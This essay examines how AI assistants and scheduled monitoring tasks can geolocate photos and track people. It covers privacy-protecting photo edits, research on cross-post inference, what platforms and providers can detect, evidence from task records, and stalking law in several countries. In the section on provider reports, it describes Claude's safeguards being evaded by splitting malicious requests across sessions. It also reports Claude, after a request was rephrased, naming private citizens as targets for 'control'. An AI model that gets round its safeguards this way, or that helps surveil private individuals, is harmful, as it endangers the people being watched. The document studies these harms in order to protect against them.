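If a few small details reveal where a photo was taken, changing them should protect the person who posts it. Shi and colleagues built software that automatically picks a false location that fits the general look of the scene, then changes a few details to match. In a photo of a tall ship in San Diego, the software changed the ship's name and replaced its American flag with an Australian one, and the model then placed the ship in Sydney.

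The edits cut Gemini-3-Flash's success rate within 1 km from 25.71% to 3.81%, and within 25 km from 58.48% to 12%. They took about 36 seconds and cost about six cents a photo. Removing the telling details was much less effective than using a consistent set of false clues. Against GPT-5-mini, removal lowered the 1 km rate from 16.95% to 10.86%, while false clues lowered it to 2.48%. Luo and colleagues had run into the same problem when they blurred clues, because the model could use others.

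The locations of some photos remained easy to identify after editing. In about a third of these cases, the scene's combination of features was too distinctive for local edits to disguise. In the rest, the model detected conflicting clues and rejected the false ones.

Wang and colleagues' software leaves the signs as they are and disrupts how a model processes the image, using changes too slight for people to notice. It brought the 1 km rate below 5% on commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. An advantage is that the photo still looks truthful to her friends. Shi and colleagues object that such changes may depend on how particular models work and stop protecting anyone when new models arrive. A watcher can save a photo today and try it on next year's model, so this would be a serious weakness against monitoring, and one that rewritten signs don't share because their text stays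 wrong.

Rewriting a photo makes it false, and a café owner who wants customers can't post photos that place her café in Sydney. As with making a profile private, the person being watched also has to do all the work, and she can do it only for photos she posts herself. The runner's club took and posted the group photos, so the runner never had a chance to edit them.

### Ten photos instead of one

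The rates so far are for a single photo, but a monitoring task collects many. Suppose Gemini-3-Flash has a 25.71% chance of placing each photo within 1 km, and the chances are independent. With ten photos, the probability that it places at least one within 1 km is 1 − 0.7429¹⁰, or about 95%. With the protective edits, the chance for each photo is 3.81%, and the probability of at least one correct placement in ten is still 1 − 0.9619¹⁰, or about 32%.

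Ten unedited photos would give the watcher two or three correct placements on average and seven or eight wrong ones, all with equally exact coordinates, so he can't tell from the coordinates which are right. If all ten photos come from one neighbourhood, agreement between the guesses may help him, because the correct ones will land close together while the wrong ones may scatter. This requires at least two correct guesses, and the edits do much more to prevent two than to prevent one.

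| Independent photos | At least one correct, unedited | At least one correct, edited | At least two correct, unedited | At least two correct, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 4% | – | – |
| 3 | 59% | 11% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 10 | 95% | 32% | 77% | 5% |
| 30 | Over 99% | 69% | Over 99% | 32% |

However, photos of one neighbourhood are not independent, because they share the same building style, the same trees and often the same bus shelter. If the model can't place one of them, it will probably struggle with the others too. In the extreme case, ten nearly identical photos of one street give the same 26% chance of a correct placement as a single photo.

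The true figure is presumably somewhere between 26% and 95%, and a made-up example shows how far below 95% it could be. Suppose half of all neighbourhoods are easy, with a 45% chance of a correct placement per photo, and half are hard, with a 6.4% chance. The average per photo is still 25.7%. Ten photos from an easy neighbourhood make a correct placement almost certain, but ten from a hard one give only a 48% chance, so the overall figure is about 74%.

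Agreement between guesses is less reliable for the same reason. If her suburb looks like one in another city, the model may place six photos in that city, and the watcher will be confident about the wrong location.

A series of photos can also weaken edits meant to hide where a person is. If one edited photo of her street points to Sydney and the next to Lisbon, a watcher who compares them can spot the editing and may discard the false details. Shi and colleagues suggest giving all photos of a place the same false location, but they haven't tested this.

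The multiplication above leaves out that one person's photos can help locate each other. Jiang and colleagues studied software that locates a photo by matching it against about four million others whose locations are known. For 568 of the test photos, the best match was another picture by the same photographer, and the software placed 78% of those photos within 1 km of where they were taken. When the researchers replaced that match with the best one from someone else, the figure fell to 5%. A former partner who remembers where she took her older pictures already has a small collection like this, so each photo he manages to place may make the next one easier.

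### Clues that work only in combination

A watcher can combine clues from several posts to derive a fact that none of them reveals alone, which is known as cross-post inference. The D.C. Circuit made the same point about a month of car journeys. For example, one post might include a delivery screenshot that shows a corner of a map, another might mention a favourite snack shop, and a third might show the station its author passes on the way home. Together they may be enough to identify a block of flats.

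In *What Your Posts Reveal*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a test of what posts and photos reveal, using 50 invented users with 500 posts and 1,569 images between them. The researchers first studied 318 real accounts on Instagram and the Chinese network Rednote to learn how people reveal private information, then had an AI model write the invented users' lives and plant the clues. The posts leaked 781 private facts, of which 8% were stated openly and 63.4% could be worked out only by combining posts.

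The researchers decided how to distribute the clues, and they say they designed the test for controlled comparison. It can show how well software combines scattered clues, but not how often real accounts contain them, so the 63.4% is not an estimate of how much real accounts reveal.

Peng and colleagues also wanted a measure that treats an exact address as worse than a city, and a home address as worse than a favourite dish. They give each leaked fact a sensitivity *s* from 1 to 5, and each answer a precision *g* from 0 (wrong) to 1 (correct at the finest level). The exposure score is then:

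Exposure score = sum of (*g* × *s*) ÷ sum of *s*

Suppose a woman's posts reveal her home address, with a sensitivity of 4, and her favourite food, with a sensitivity of 1. A program that gets the food exactly right and the address wrong scores (0 × 4 + 1 × 1) ÷ 5, or 0.2. A program that misses the food but finds the right district, with a precision of perhaps 0.6, scores (0.6 × 4 + 0 × 1) ÷ 5, or 0.48. It would score 0.8 if it found the exact address. A simple count would give both programs one correct answer out of two.

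The researchers' system, Argus, scored 0.55, while the best alternative, a single AI agent with the same search and map tools, scored 0.44. The gap was wider on facts that required several posts, 0.56 to 0.39. These scores cover 28 kinds of fact, including health, income and pets, so they don't measure how often Argus found a user's home.

Argus did better mainly because it kept a record of uncertain clues and returned to them when a later post clarified them. Without that record, its score on cross-post facts fell from 0.56 to 0.38, about the same as the ordinary agent's. This suggests that a monitoring task with notes from earlier runs could combine clues that a task without them would miss. But Argus had all of a user's posts from the start, which makes it more like a very thorough one-off search. A monitoring task receives posts one at a time and has to select which clues to keep before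 later posts show which ones matter.

When the researchers removed the step in which Argus verified its evidence, it got more facts at least roughly right, but its exposure score fell from 0.55 to 0.50 because the answers were vaguer or concerned less sensitive facts. A monitoring task that skips verification may therefore gather more roughly correct facts about someone but be less precise about where she lives.

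The test is partly circular, because Gemini 3.1 Pro invented the users and planned the clues, and was also one of the models Argus used to find those clues. Another AI model graded the answers. Real people leave clues by accident, contradict themselves and post pictures of other people's houses, so their feeds may well be harder to interpret. They also post for years, while each invented user had only ten posts.

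### Tests on real people

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 251 volunteers for *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, a photo album study that introduced a system named HolmesEye. Each volunteer chose ten photos and supplied the correct answers for twelve personal attributes, such as region, occupation and daily routine. In a test on 50 of the volunteers, Claude-3.7-Sonnet's accuracy rose from 62.2% with five photos to 79.7% with ten, but an eleventh photo added less than half a percentage point.

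The full HolmesEye system scored 90.5%, compared with 75.5% for human judges. It took about three and a half minutes per person, while the judges took about eleven and a half. The volunteers had picked photos that hinted at the answers, which made the task easier than it would be in real life. Some had also replaced their own pictures with similar public ones to protect themselves. "Region" is a far coarser target than a street, so the results are better evidence that the system can profile someone than that it can find their home.

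A larger study, *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026), had 465 consenting participants install an app that passed some of the data on their phones to AI models. The app could collect ten photos, up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, the contact list and the phone's current location. The models often made accurate and invasive inferences about the participants and people in their social circle, who hadn't installed anything. This resembles what an assistant could learn from a user's connected accounts. It tells us less about what a stranger's public posts reveal, and each participant's data was a snapshot from a single day.

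Text posted over a long period can also reveal location, though only roughly. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) estimates which American state users of the discussion site Reddit live in from their whole posting history, including their choice of words, the communities they join and the times at which they post. The researchers trained their model on users who had mentioned their home state, because nobody has a list of where Reddit users live. Those users may differ from people who are careful not to mention it, such as a woman in hiding.

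No published study appears to have followed consenting people's public posts for months and measured how long software takes to find their homes or identify their routines. Such a study would answer many of the questions for which the arithmetic gives only a range, such as how much photos of one neighbourhood repeat each other and how often a watcher would settle on the wrong address. It would be awkward to run, because the researchers would hold records of where several hundred people live and when they are usually out.

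## Who can notice that a person is being watched

A runner can't tell that her former partner has an AI assistant read her club's web page every evening. The club's website may log the visits, and the company that runs the assistant stores the instruction that triggers them. The runner knows who might want to find her, but she can't see the visits or the instruction.

The table compares a one-off search and a monitoring task with two older ways of following someone: spyware on her phone and a Bluetooth tracker hidden in her bag.

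| Method | What the watched person can see | What the platform can see | What the assistant's provider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off search | Nothing, unless the site lists its viewers | One visit, or none | One request in a long chat history |
| Monitoring task | The same, until the user acts on an alert | Regular visits, or none | A stored instruction, a schedule and past results |
| Spyware on a phone | Perhaps an unfamiliar app, or a warning from security software | The victim using her own account | Nothing |
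| Hidden tracker | A warning on her phone, a sound, or the tag itself | Nothing | Nothing |

Spyware and trackers don't need an AI assistant, so the company that sells the spyware or runs the tracker's network has the records instead.

Spyware and trackers both put something on or near the victim, so she has a chance of finding it and other people can count cases. Jadhav and colleagues cite a 2023 report in which the security company Kaspersky found that stalkerware had affected more than 31,000 people in 175 countries. That must be an undercount, because a company can only count what it detects. No security company could count even some of the cases involving monitoring tasks, because a scan of the runner's phone would find nothing.

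### Why reading leaves no trace

When a browser or an assistant loads a public page, it sends a request to the website's server, and the server sends back the page. The person who wrote the page takes no part in this and isn't notified of any visit, so running a task more often doesn't make it more noticeable to her.

Some platforms do tell users who has looked at them, as Norway's salary register does. LinkedIn shows members some of the people who have viewed their profiles, and Instagram lists the accounts that have watched a story, a post that disappears after a day. These lists leave out anyone who reads a page without logging in, and they can't show whether the viewer was a person or their AI assistant.

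Viewer lists can also expose people who monitor someone to protect themselves. If a violent man could see a list of who viewed his posts, it would include the survivor who has her assistant check them every morning.

The watched person usually finds out only from what the watcher does. If the runner's former partner turns up at a race she mentioned only online, she can infer that he knows about the post. She still can't tell whether he set up a task, looked for himself or heard about it from a friend, and may well blame the friend.

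### How a phone detects a hidden tracker

A Bluetooth tracker is a small tag that people attach to keys or luggage. It broadcasts a short radio signal. Strangers' phones pick up the signal and report their own location, and the owner looks up the latest report. Anyone can hide a tag in another person's bag and track them the same way.

Apple and Google use a location tag's own signal to warn the person being tracked. *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers* (Ledvina, Eddinger and colleagues, 2026) sets out the two companies' requirements for manufacturers. A tag has to detect whether its owner's phone is nearby. Once the two have been apart for more than 30 minutes, the tag switches to "separated" mode and changes one bit in its signal, which it broadcasts at least every four seconds. If another person's phone keeps picking up the same separated tag as that person moves around, the phone displays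 a warning. The person can then make the tag play a sound and get instructions for disabling it.

A woman's phone can detect that a tag is travelling with her only if it recognises the tag as the same one it picked up earlier. A permanent address would make this easy, but it would also let anyone with a receiver follow the tag's owner. The tag therefore changes its address every 15 minutes while it is near its owner, and only every 24 hours when it is separated from them. This gives the woman's phone up to a day to detect the tag before its address changes.

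Delano, Lowell and Prabhu (2026), in *DULT Threat Model*, report criticism that protections against unwanted tracking can make it easier to track someone through her own tag if the tag's address doesn't change often enough. They point to a cryptographic method that may avoid this trade-off. They also want the warning to reveal no more about the tag's owner than the last two digits of a phone number and a mostly hidden email address, because the tag may just be lost.

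The warnings don't always help. A child with a tag in their backpack may get a warning and not understand it. Other passengers' tags on a train can set off false alarms, and someone who gets several may ignore a real one. A victim who has found one tag may stop looking and miss a second in her car.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers (DULT) that wants any phone to be able to detect any manufacturer's tag. The group's charter, in the IETF's *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers (dult)*, set July 2025 as the date for submitting a standard. In April 2026 the IETF listed both drafts of the technical protocol as expired, which happens when nobody updates a draft for six months. The group did publish a new version of its threat model in August. Delano and colleagues write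 that detection is for now up to individual manufacturers and phone systems, whose methods may not be compatible.

### Whether a web page could give the same warning

A phone can warn its owner that a tag is following her because the tag has to broadcast close enough for the phone to receive the signal. When an assistant reads the runner's club page, the traffic passes between the provider's computers and the club's server, so her phone can't detect it. DULT can't warn her about this kind of monitoring either. Delano and colleagues say their threat model probably doesn't apply to social media accounts, or to monitoring apps that work without a tag.

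A woman being watched this way would have to learn of it from somebody else. The provider could tell her, since it has the instruction, but it would first have to work out which of the many women with her name the task concerns and how to contact her. Doing this for every task would require a directory of people and their contact details, which would itself be dangerous. The provider would also tell a violent man that a survivor is monitoring him, and a charity's singer that a reporter is doing the same.

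A platform already knows which account belongs to whom, so it could send a weaker warning. For example, it could tell a member that AI assistants had opened her page 30 times this month, without saying who sent them. DULT makes the same compromise, telling people that they are being tracked but not by whom. The survivor watching the man would probably be safe, unless he could guess that only she would bother to check his page.

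The scheme would work only if assistants identified themselves to the websites they visit, and only for pages they open directly. The count would also include recruiters' agents, a cousin's weekly round-up and software that checks for broken links. A woman in hiding might want the number anyway. Most people would come to treat it like the false alarms on the train and stop reading it after a few months.

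### What the platform's records show

A web server typically logs the time of each request, the internet address it came from and a short description of the software that sent it. Commercial scrapers stand out in these logs because they load thousands of profiles, often at regular intervals and from data centre addresses.

An hourly task that monitors one person makes only 24 visits a day, hardly more than a jealous person might make by hand. The visits may well come from a data centre, so the platform might conclude that an AI assistant is reading the page. But a large provider's computers send requests for millions of users, so the platform can't tell which user is behind a given visit.

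The platform often has no record that an assistant looked up a person's page. Search engines copy public pages into an index to answer queries quickly, and an assistant that searches the web may get what it needs from that index without visiting the page. The platform's logs then show only the search engine's crawler, which visits everyone's public pages.

If an assistant works through the user's own browser while he is signed in, the platform knows whose account is reading, but the assistant's visits look like his. The platform could still count how often one account opens another's profile, though a very high count might come from either an obsessed former partner or a grandmother who likes the photos.

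The platform knows whom its members have blocked. This information would help a provider a great deal, because a block is a fairly clear sign that a particular person's attention is unwelcome. When a user sets up a daily check on a named woman who has blocked him, the provider doesn't know about the block and the platform doesn't know about the check. They could compare records, but then two large companies would be sharing data about who has fallen out with whom.

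### Why a stored task may be easier to detect

Someone who keeps track of a person through separate searches may ask about a running club in one chat, a new employer in another and a photo in a third, perhaps weeks apart. Each search may look harmless by itself, so the provider has to connect them to notice the monitoring.

A monitoring task puts much of the evidence that a person is being watched in one record. The instruction usually identifies the person, the schedule shows how often the user wants to check, and the results show what the task has found. A provider could search its stored tasks for those that run every day and concern a private individual. If the user instead checked on the person through a hundred separate chats, no similar search would find them.

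Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian user who was developing malicious software. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into small pieces across several sessions. This is indirect evidence about monitoring, since the case concerned hacking tools, but the difficulty of connecting separate sessions is the same.

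The record may not show who is being watched. An instruction may refer to a web page without naming anybody, or use a name that a novelist and a schoolteacher share. Even when the record is clear, judging the task is much harder than finding it.

### What providers have found

In February 2025, OpenAI published the first detailed case, *Operation “Peer Review”*. It describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, whose users wrote sales pitches for a tool that monitored social media. According to the pitches, the tool searched posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms for calls to demonstrate about human rights in China, and passed the results to the Chinese authorities. One user had ChatGPT correct the tool's code.

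OpenAI banned the accounts but could not see whether anyone had used the tool. For the analysis, the code mostly specified Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta that anyone can run on their own computer. The company found no sign that the tool ran on OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) reported similar cases. One user wanted promotional material for a social media "probe". Another wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn when certain Uyghurs travelled. Neither asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI called its evidence "a limited snapshot".

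OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (June 2026) describes a request that came closer to a monitoring task. Users, again probably in China, asked ChatGPT to design a system that would automatically collect posts by "key persons", keep logs and send risk notifications. ChatGPT replied with about 500 words of general advice on storing data and left out how to collect it.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes active surveillance operations that the company disrupted between January and July. A local state security bureau in China used Claude to produce daily briefings on overseas dissidents and civil-society groups, and asked it for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. A municipal cyber police unit had an automated process that tracked, among other things, a prominent dissident's account. Another operation, also on a daily cycle, compiled files on religious figures across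 Asia, and its targets included private citizens.

Anthropic banned the accounts in all these cases, but its safeguards had worked unevenly. Claude refused one request for a weekly report, but after the user rephrased it, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". In another case it complied across many sessions without intervention. So a provider can store a clear record of daily monitoring and still take some time to notice the monitoring.

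The reports show that providers can find organised surveillance, but nobody knows how many operations they missed. Anthropic also says it selected the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones.

They are even weaker evidence about a former partner. State security offices leave many clues, such as official templates, police jargon, long lists of targets and groups of linked accounts. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company also gets leads from intelligence partners and public sources, but neither is likely to mention a man who follows his ex-wife. OpenAI did report Darren Zhou, who was watching his former girlfriend, but he had told ChatGPT he was going to kill her, whereas a one-line request for news about a woman contains no threat.

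### What providers can't see

A provider's ban stops only the part of an operation that depends on that provider. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the platform kept working because it runs on local models. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company had seen others move to open models when its safeguards got in their way.

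OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT for help with a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. OpenAI learned what happened next only because the user later returned to have ChatGPT edit status reports. The reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help and that the wider effort used AI models running on the operators' own machines.

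A private person with a self-hosted agent and an open model can stay out of a provider's records in the same way, and would have no reason to send status reports to anyone. If he uses a commercial model instead, its provider might have to recognise the monitoring from a series of separate requests, because the schedule and notes are on his computer.

Collection and analysis can also happen in different places. One operation in Anthropic's report used separate software to extract messages in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups, then gave the messages to Claude. Anthropic could see what the user did with the messages, but the collection took place elsewhere.

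### What scanning costs other users

Providers have to examine what their users write to find these cases. According to OpenAI's first report, one user had ChatGPT draft what looked like an end-of-year performance review. The same access covers every other user's performance reviews and letters to doctors and divorce lawyers.

Scanning stored tasks is less intrusive than scanning whole conversations, because a task is short and the user wrote it to be carried out. But a reporter's tasks still show whom she is investigating, perhaps months before she publishes. The survivor's task shows whom she is afraid of, and its schedule may show how afraid she is. If a provider compiled a list of users who watch named people, the police, hackers and the people being watched might all want it.

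If a provider used software to detect abusive monitoring tasks, most of the people flagged would probably be innocent. Suppose the provider stores ten million monitoring tasks, and one in a thousand is abusive. The software catches 90% of the abusive tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 9,000 abusive tasks and 99,900 harmless ones, so about eleven in twelve flagged tasks would be harmless. Even if the software wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless tasks, they would still make up slightly more than half of those flagged.

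These numbers are invented, and the true share of abusive tasks could be much higher or lower. But abuse is presumably rare among tasks that mostly track parcels and flat listings, and even a good test for something rare produces many false alarms. The survivor is one of the people most likely to set one off. The harm depends on what happens to a flagged user. Answering a question takes her half a minute, but the harm is far greater if an employee reads her chats or the provider reports her to the police.

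This is a reason for providers to scan narrowly and react mildly to a first flag, rather than to avoid scanning altogether, because the person being monitored can't check the task herself. A separate question is whether a provider should check a task when it is created or each time it runs.

### Task records as evidence

If the runner does find out and asks a court to order her former partner to leave her alone, a tracker would be evidence she could show the judge. The tracker also has an identifier, and the specification by Ledvina and colleagues provides for a registry of owners that can be made available to law enforcement. If he used a monitoring task instead, the main evidence is in his account and on the provider's computers.

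A scheduled task could be very good evidence. A search history shows that he looked her up, but he can say he was curious that evening. A task contains an instruction, probably in his own words, and a schedule that shows he meant to keep looking. Its past results would show what he had learned, perhaps including news of the race two days before he turned up at it.

Getting hold of the record is harder. Users can export their personal data from ChatGPT, and her lawyer might reasonably ask him for that file. But according to OpenAI, these exports currently omit scheduled tasks, as well as shared task links and the saved instructions behind them. Even a complete, unaltered export therefore can't show that he never had a task. The lawyer would do better to ask for the list on the Scheduled page, its past results and the conversation in which he set the task up.

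Deleting a task from the Scheduled page doesn't delete that conversation. If he deletes the conversation instead, the task only pauses, and any link he has shared keeps working. The link alone wouldn't prove who wrote the instructions, though.

OpenAI's Compliance API, which lets enterprise customers retrieve records, includes scheduled tasks. If someone sets up a monitoring task on their employer's account, the employer may be able to retrieve it. OpenAI's help page on scheduled tasks doesn't cover how the police or a court would get a task from a personal account, or how long OpenAI keeps a task after the user deletes it.

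People who study state surveillance have called for better record-keeping. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), from the privacy site anoni.net, reports that researchers at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates spyware, responded to Anthropic's report in October. They urged AI companies to do more to disclose misuse and notify people, detect and refuse it, and preserve evidence. Preserving evidence matters for the runner too. Banning her former partner stops the task, but if the provider later deletes his data, it may destroy the best proof that the task existed.

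A task record can also be misleading. ChatGPT sometimes creates tasks itself, such as a weekly finance update when a user connects a bank account, so a user may not have written every task in his account. Abusers often know their partners' passwords, so one could set up a task in the victim's account to make her look like the stalker. Even a genuine task shows only what the user asked for, and a court would need other evidence that he read the alerts.

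If the watcher used a self-hosted agent, an investigator may have no provider to ask. But an agent such as OpenClaw keeps its notes on the watcher's computer, so an investigator with lawful access to that computer might find the instruction and months of observations, unless the watcher has deleted them.

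## When the law treats repeated watching as stalking or surveillance

Suppose the runner does get hold of the task record. It shows that her former partner had an assistant read her club's page every evening for a year. He never wrote to her or came near her. Whether he has committed a crime depends on where they live, and in many places nobody could tell her for certain.

Stalking laws vary, but most have three elements. The accused must have followed a course of conduct, meaning a pattern of repeated acts. They must have had a guilty state of mind, which in some places means intending to harm or frighten and in others only failing to realise what any sensible person would have. Their conduct must also have caused fear or distress, or been likely to. A monitoring task is repetitive by nature, but the person who set it up may mean no harm, and the person being monitored can't be afraid of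 it if they don't know about it.

### One instruction, hundreds of runs

The US federal stalking statute, section 2261A of title 18, covers people who stalk across state lines or through channels such as the internet. Federal law defines a course of conduct as two or more acts that show a continuity of purpose. In England and Wales, a course of conduct under the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 means two or more incidents, according to Waltham Forest Council's guidance for residents (2023). The former partner's task ran 365 times, but he typed only one instruction, so his lawyer could argue that he acted once.

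No court appears to have ruled on whether monitoring someone through a scheduled AI task is stalking or surveillance, and older cases help only a little. In *Kelly v DPP* (2002), a man left a woman three voicemails within five minutes, and she listened to them all in one sitting. The English court still found a course of conduct, because he had made three calls. If judges count what the accused did, that favours someone who set up the monitoring with one instruction. But the Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's assistant the user's tool, and a court that took the same view might treat each run of the task as a separate act by the user.

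A prosecutor may not need to count the task's runs. If the former partner opened alerts on ten evenings, he looked at news of her ten times. The English list of stalking behaviour also covers "acts or omissions", so a prosecutor could argue that he repeated the conduct each time he read an alert and left the task running. Turning up at one of her races would clearly be a further act.

Some laws can cover a single act of watching if it is prolonged. In the Australian state of Victoria, an amended definition came into force on 26 April 2026. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Case Study Stalking* (2026), a course of conduct can be either conduct on more than one occasion or protracted conduct, provided it shows a continuity of purpose. Singapore's Ministry of Law likewise tells victims in *Online stalking* that a single episode may be enough if it is prolonged. A monitoring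 task that runs for a year is protracted even if a court decides that it was one act.

### What the watcher has to intend

Congress added surveillance to the federal stalking statute in 2006, according to a note on govinfo (2010), the US government's publishing site. The official text there covers surveillance only when it is done "with intent to kill, injure, harass, or intimidate". A man who tracks a woman's evenings so that he can ambush her has that intent, but a man who misses her and wants to know how she is doing does not, even if she would be horrified to learn he was watching. Either man could give an AI agent the instruction "tell me anything new about her", so a prosecutor would need other evidence of intent, such as threats or what he did with the alerts.

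English law requires less proof of the watcher's state of mind. Under section 2A of the 1997 Act, it is enough that he knew or ought to have known that his conduct amounted to harassment, so a man who sincerely believes his watching is romantic can be guilty.

Section 2A also gives examples of behaviour associated with stalking, and two of them, "monitoring the use by a person of the internet" and "watching or spying on a person", could almost describe a monitoring task. Matching an example would not be enough in the runner's case, because prosecutors must also show that the course of conduct amounted to harassment, which the Act says includes alarming a person or causing her distress.

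The Act has defences for people who can show that they acted reasonably in the circumstances or were trying to prevent crime. These would probably protect the survivor whose assistant checks each morning whether a violent man seems to be coming near. She would also fall outside the federal statute, because she does not intend to harass him.

### When she never finds out

All these laws are hardest to apply when a man follows a woman's public posts, never approaches her and is never caught. She has suffered no alarm or distress, so a charge under section 2A would be difficult. Hits Radio's *Stalking to be made an offence in biggest law shake-up since 2012* notes that current English law is harder to use when the victim is unaware of the stalking. The more serious English offence, section 4A, does not apply because it requires the victim to have feared violence or suffered serious alarm or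 distress.

American federal law no longer requires a stalking victim to have actually felt fear. In 2010, the part of the statute on stalking by mail or computer applied only to conduct that caused substantial emotional distress or put the victim in reasonable fear of death or serious injury. In 2013, Congress extended it to attempts to cause such distress and to conduct that "would be reasonably expected to cause" it. A prosecutor who can prove the intent therefore need not show that the victim was distressed or afraid.

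The statute's wording leaves open whether a court should assume that the target of secret watching finds out about it. The defendant can argue that nobody would expect distress from something he took care to hide. The prosecutor can answer that secret watching tends to be discovered, and that most people would be very distressed to learn they had been followed for a year. The prosecutor's reading seems better when the defendant meant to act on what he learned, because he then expected the target to find out when he acted.

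Singapore's Ministry of Law says that someone who only follows a person's public posts and regularly checks for new ones is probably not stalking, particularly if the person posting has never tried to block or discourage them. The test is whether a reasonable person would think the conduct likely to cause harassment, alarm, distress or humiliation. The ministry also considers how often and for how long the conduct occurred, its likely effect on the victim's safety, and whether the same person also followed the victim offline. Someone who has been blocked by a former partner, and now has an AI assistant read that partner's page without logging in, would be in a weaker position than an ordinary follower.

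In Maryland, a victim may first have to ask the harasser to stop. Montgomery County's *Cyberstalking* lists monitoring someone's online activity as an example of cyberstalking, but it also tells victims that state law requires them to document that request. The requirement comes from Maryland's harassment offence, and a victim can't meet it if she doesn't know that anyone is watching.

The European Union has come closest to a rule that fits silent monitoring. Article 6 of its 2024 directive on violence against women, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)105*, requires member states to criminalise "repeatedly or continuously placing a person under surveillance" by digital means. The surveillance must be intentional, without the person's consent or legal authorisation, and likely to cause that person serious harm, but the person need not have been afraid. Under the preamble,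 in the text from the Council of the EU (2024), courts should focus on whether such an act would typically cause harm. A court could therefore consider what tends to happen when violent men secretly track women who have left them.

According to the preamble, some surveillance is done for legitimate reasons. Its examples include monitoring by parents or by relatives of ill or elderly people, media monitoring, and open-source intelligence (research from public sources). Its examples of stalking methods are stolen passwords, hacked devices and stalkerware, so it is unclear whether reading open web pages would count as stalking. Member states have until June 2027 to put the directive into national law.

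| Law | State of mind | Harm | Does it reach a task she never discovers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal, section 2261A | Intent to kill, injure, harass or intimidate | Fear or distress, or conduct reasonably expected to cause distress | Perhaps, with proof of intent |
| England and Wales, section 2A | Knew or ought to have known | Harassment, including alarm or distress | Doubtful |
| England and Wales, section 4A | Knew or ought to have known | Actual fear of violence, or serious alarm or distress | No |
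| Singapore | Not covered in the ministry's guidance | Likely harassment, alarm, distress or humiliation | Unlikely for public posts |
| EU directive, Article 6 | Intentional surveillance | Likely serious harm | Possibly |

### Whether England will drop the fear requirement

English law on this point may soon change. The government commissioned the barrister Richard Wright to review the stalking legislation, and he finished in March 2026, according to a minister's statement in UK Parliament's *Stalking* (2026). On 26 November the Home Office's *Biggest shake-up of stalking laws in over a decade* (2026) announced a new standalone stalking offence, which will replace the existing two.

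Reports differ on whether prosecutors will still have to prove the victim's fear. Hits Radio says victims would no longer need to demonstrate it under the plans. *Переслідування стане одним злочином замість двох* (2026), a article in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес that relays a BBC report, says Wright recommended dropping the requirement, partly to protect people who don't know that someone is watching them. It adds that the government promised only to consider this. The government has not given a date for the bill.

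Dropping the fear requirement would help the runner, but the present law relies heavily on fear to distinguish a stalker from someone who reads the same columnist every morning. Without that requirement, a court would have to distinguish them by the watcher's purpose, his history with the watched person or how closely he followed her. Reporters and survivors would then rely much more on the defence that their watching was reasonable.

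### Orders that forbid looking

A court order can make watching a crime without any of these arguments. In England and Wales, police can ask a magistrates' court for a Stalking Protection Order. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the order can contain any restriction the court considers necessary to protect someone from a risk associated with stalking. The court decides on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Breaking the order is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Since 26 November 2026, courts have also been able to make these orders at the end of a criminal trial, even after an acquittal.

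If an order forbids the former partner to view the runner's posts, directly or through software, a single scheduled check could violate it. Proving the violation would not require a second act or evidence that she was afraid.

Much depends on the wording of the order. An order not to contact her doesn't obviously stop him from reading a public page. If the order covers only her own accounts, he can still read the race results on the club's website. The safest wording would cover any attempt to gather information about her, whoever published it.

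He may also have set up the task before the court made the order, and it will keep running until he deletes it or it reaches its end condition. English law excuses a breach if the person had a reasonable excuse. Having forgotten about the task would be a better excuse if it had found nothing for months than if it had sent him an alert that week. A court could avoid the argument by ordering him to delete any such tasks, because Stalking Protection Orders can require actions as well as prohibit them.

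The runner can benefit from an order even if she doesn't know about the task. If he has been phoning her at work, the police can ask for an order because of the calls, and the court can add a ban on monitoring. But the order provides no way to tell whether he obeys it, and some stalkers, such as Brett Dadig, have violated protective orders.

Under US federal law, stalking someone in violation of a restraining order carries a minimum sentence of one year in prison. This penalty applies only if the conduct was already stalking, so it does not make lawful reading a crime.

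### Stricter rules for the police than for a former partner

A British police officer might need permission before doing what the runner's former partner did. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 sets out how "directed surveillance" is authorised. This is covert surveillance that forms part of a specific investigation and is likely to produce private information about someone. The government's *Covert surveillance and property interference code of practice* explains how this applies to social media.

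An officer who searches for a name to check whether a suspect has an online presence is unlikely to need authorisation. If the officer then decides to monitor the profile or keep information from it on record, the code advises considering an authorisation. The factors it lists include repeated viewing, whether the information is likely to show a pattern of lifestyle, and whether the officer will combine it with other sources. Earlier guidance from the Office of Surveillance Commissioners warned that repeat viewing of open sites might count as directed surveillance, depending on the case.

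Under the code, purpose matters as well as repetition. If a customs officer looks at a profile only once but intends to record the person's habits, intentions and associations, authorisation may still be advisable. The aggregation argument led to the same conclusion about a one-off request to summarise six years of running results.

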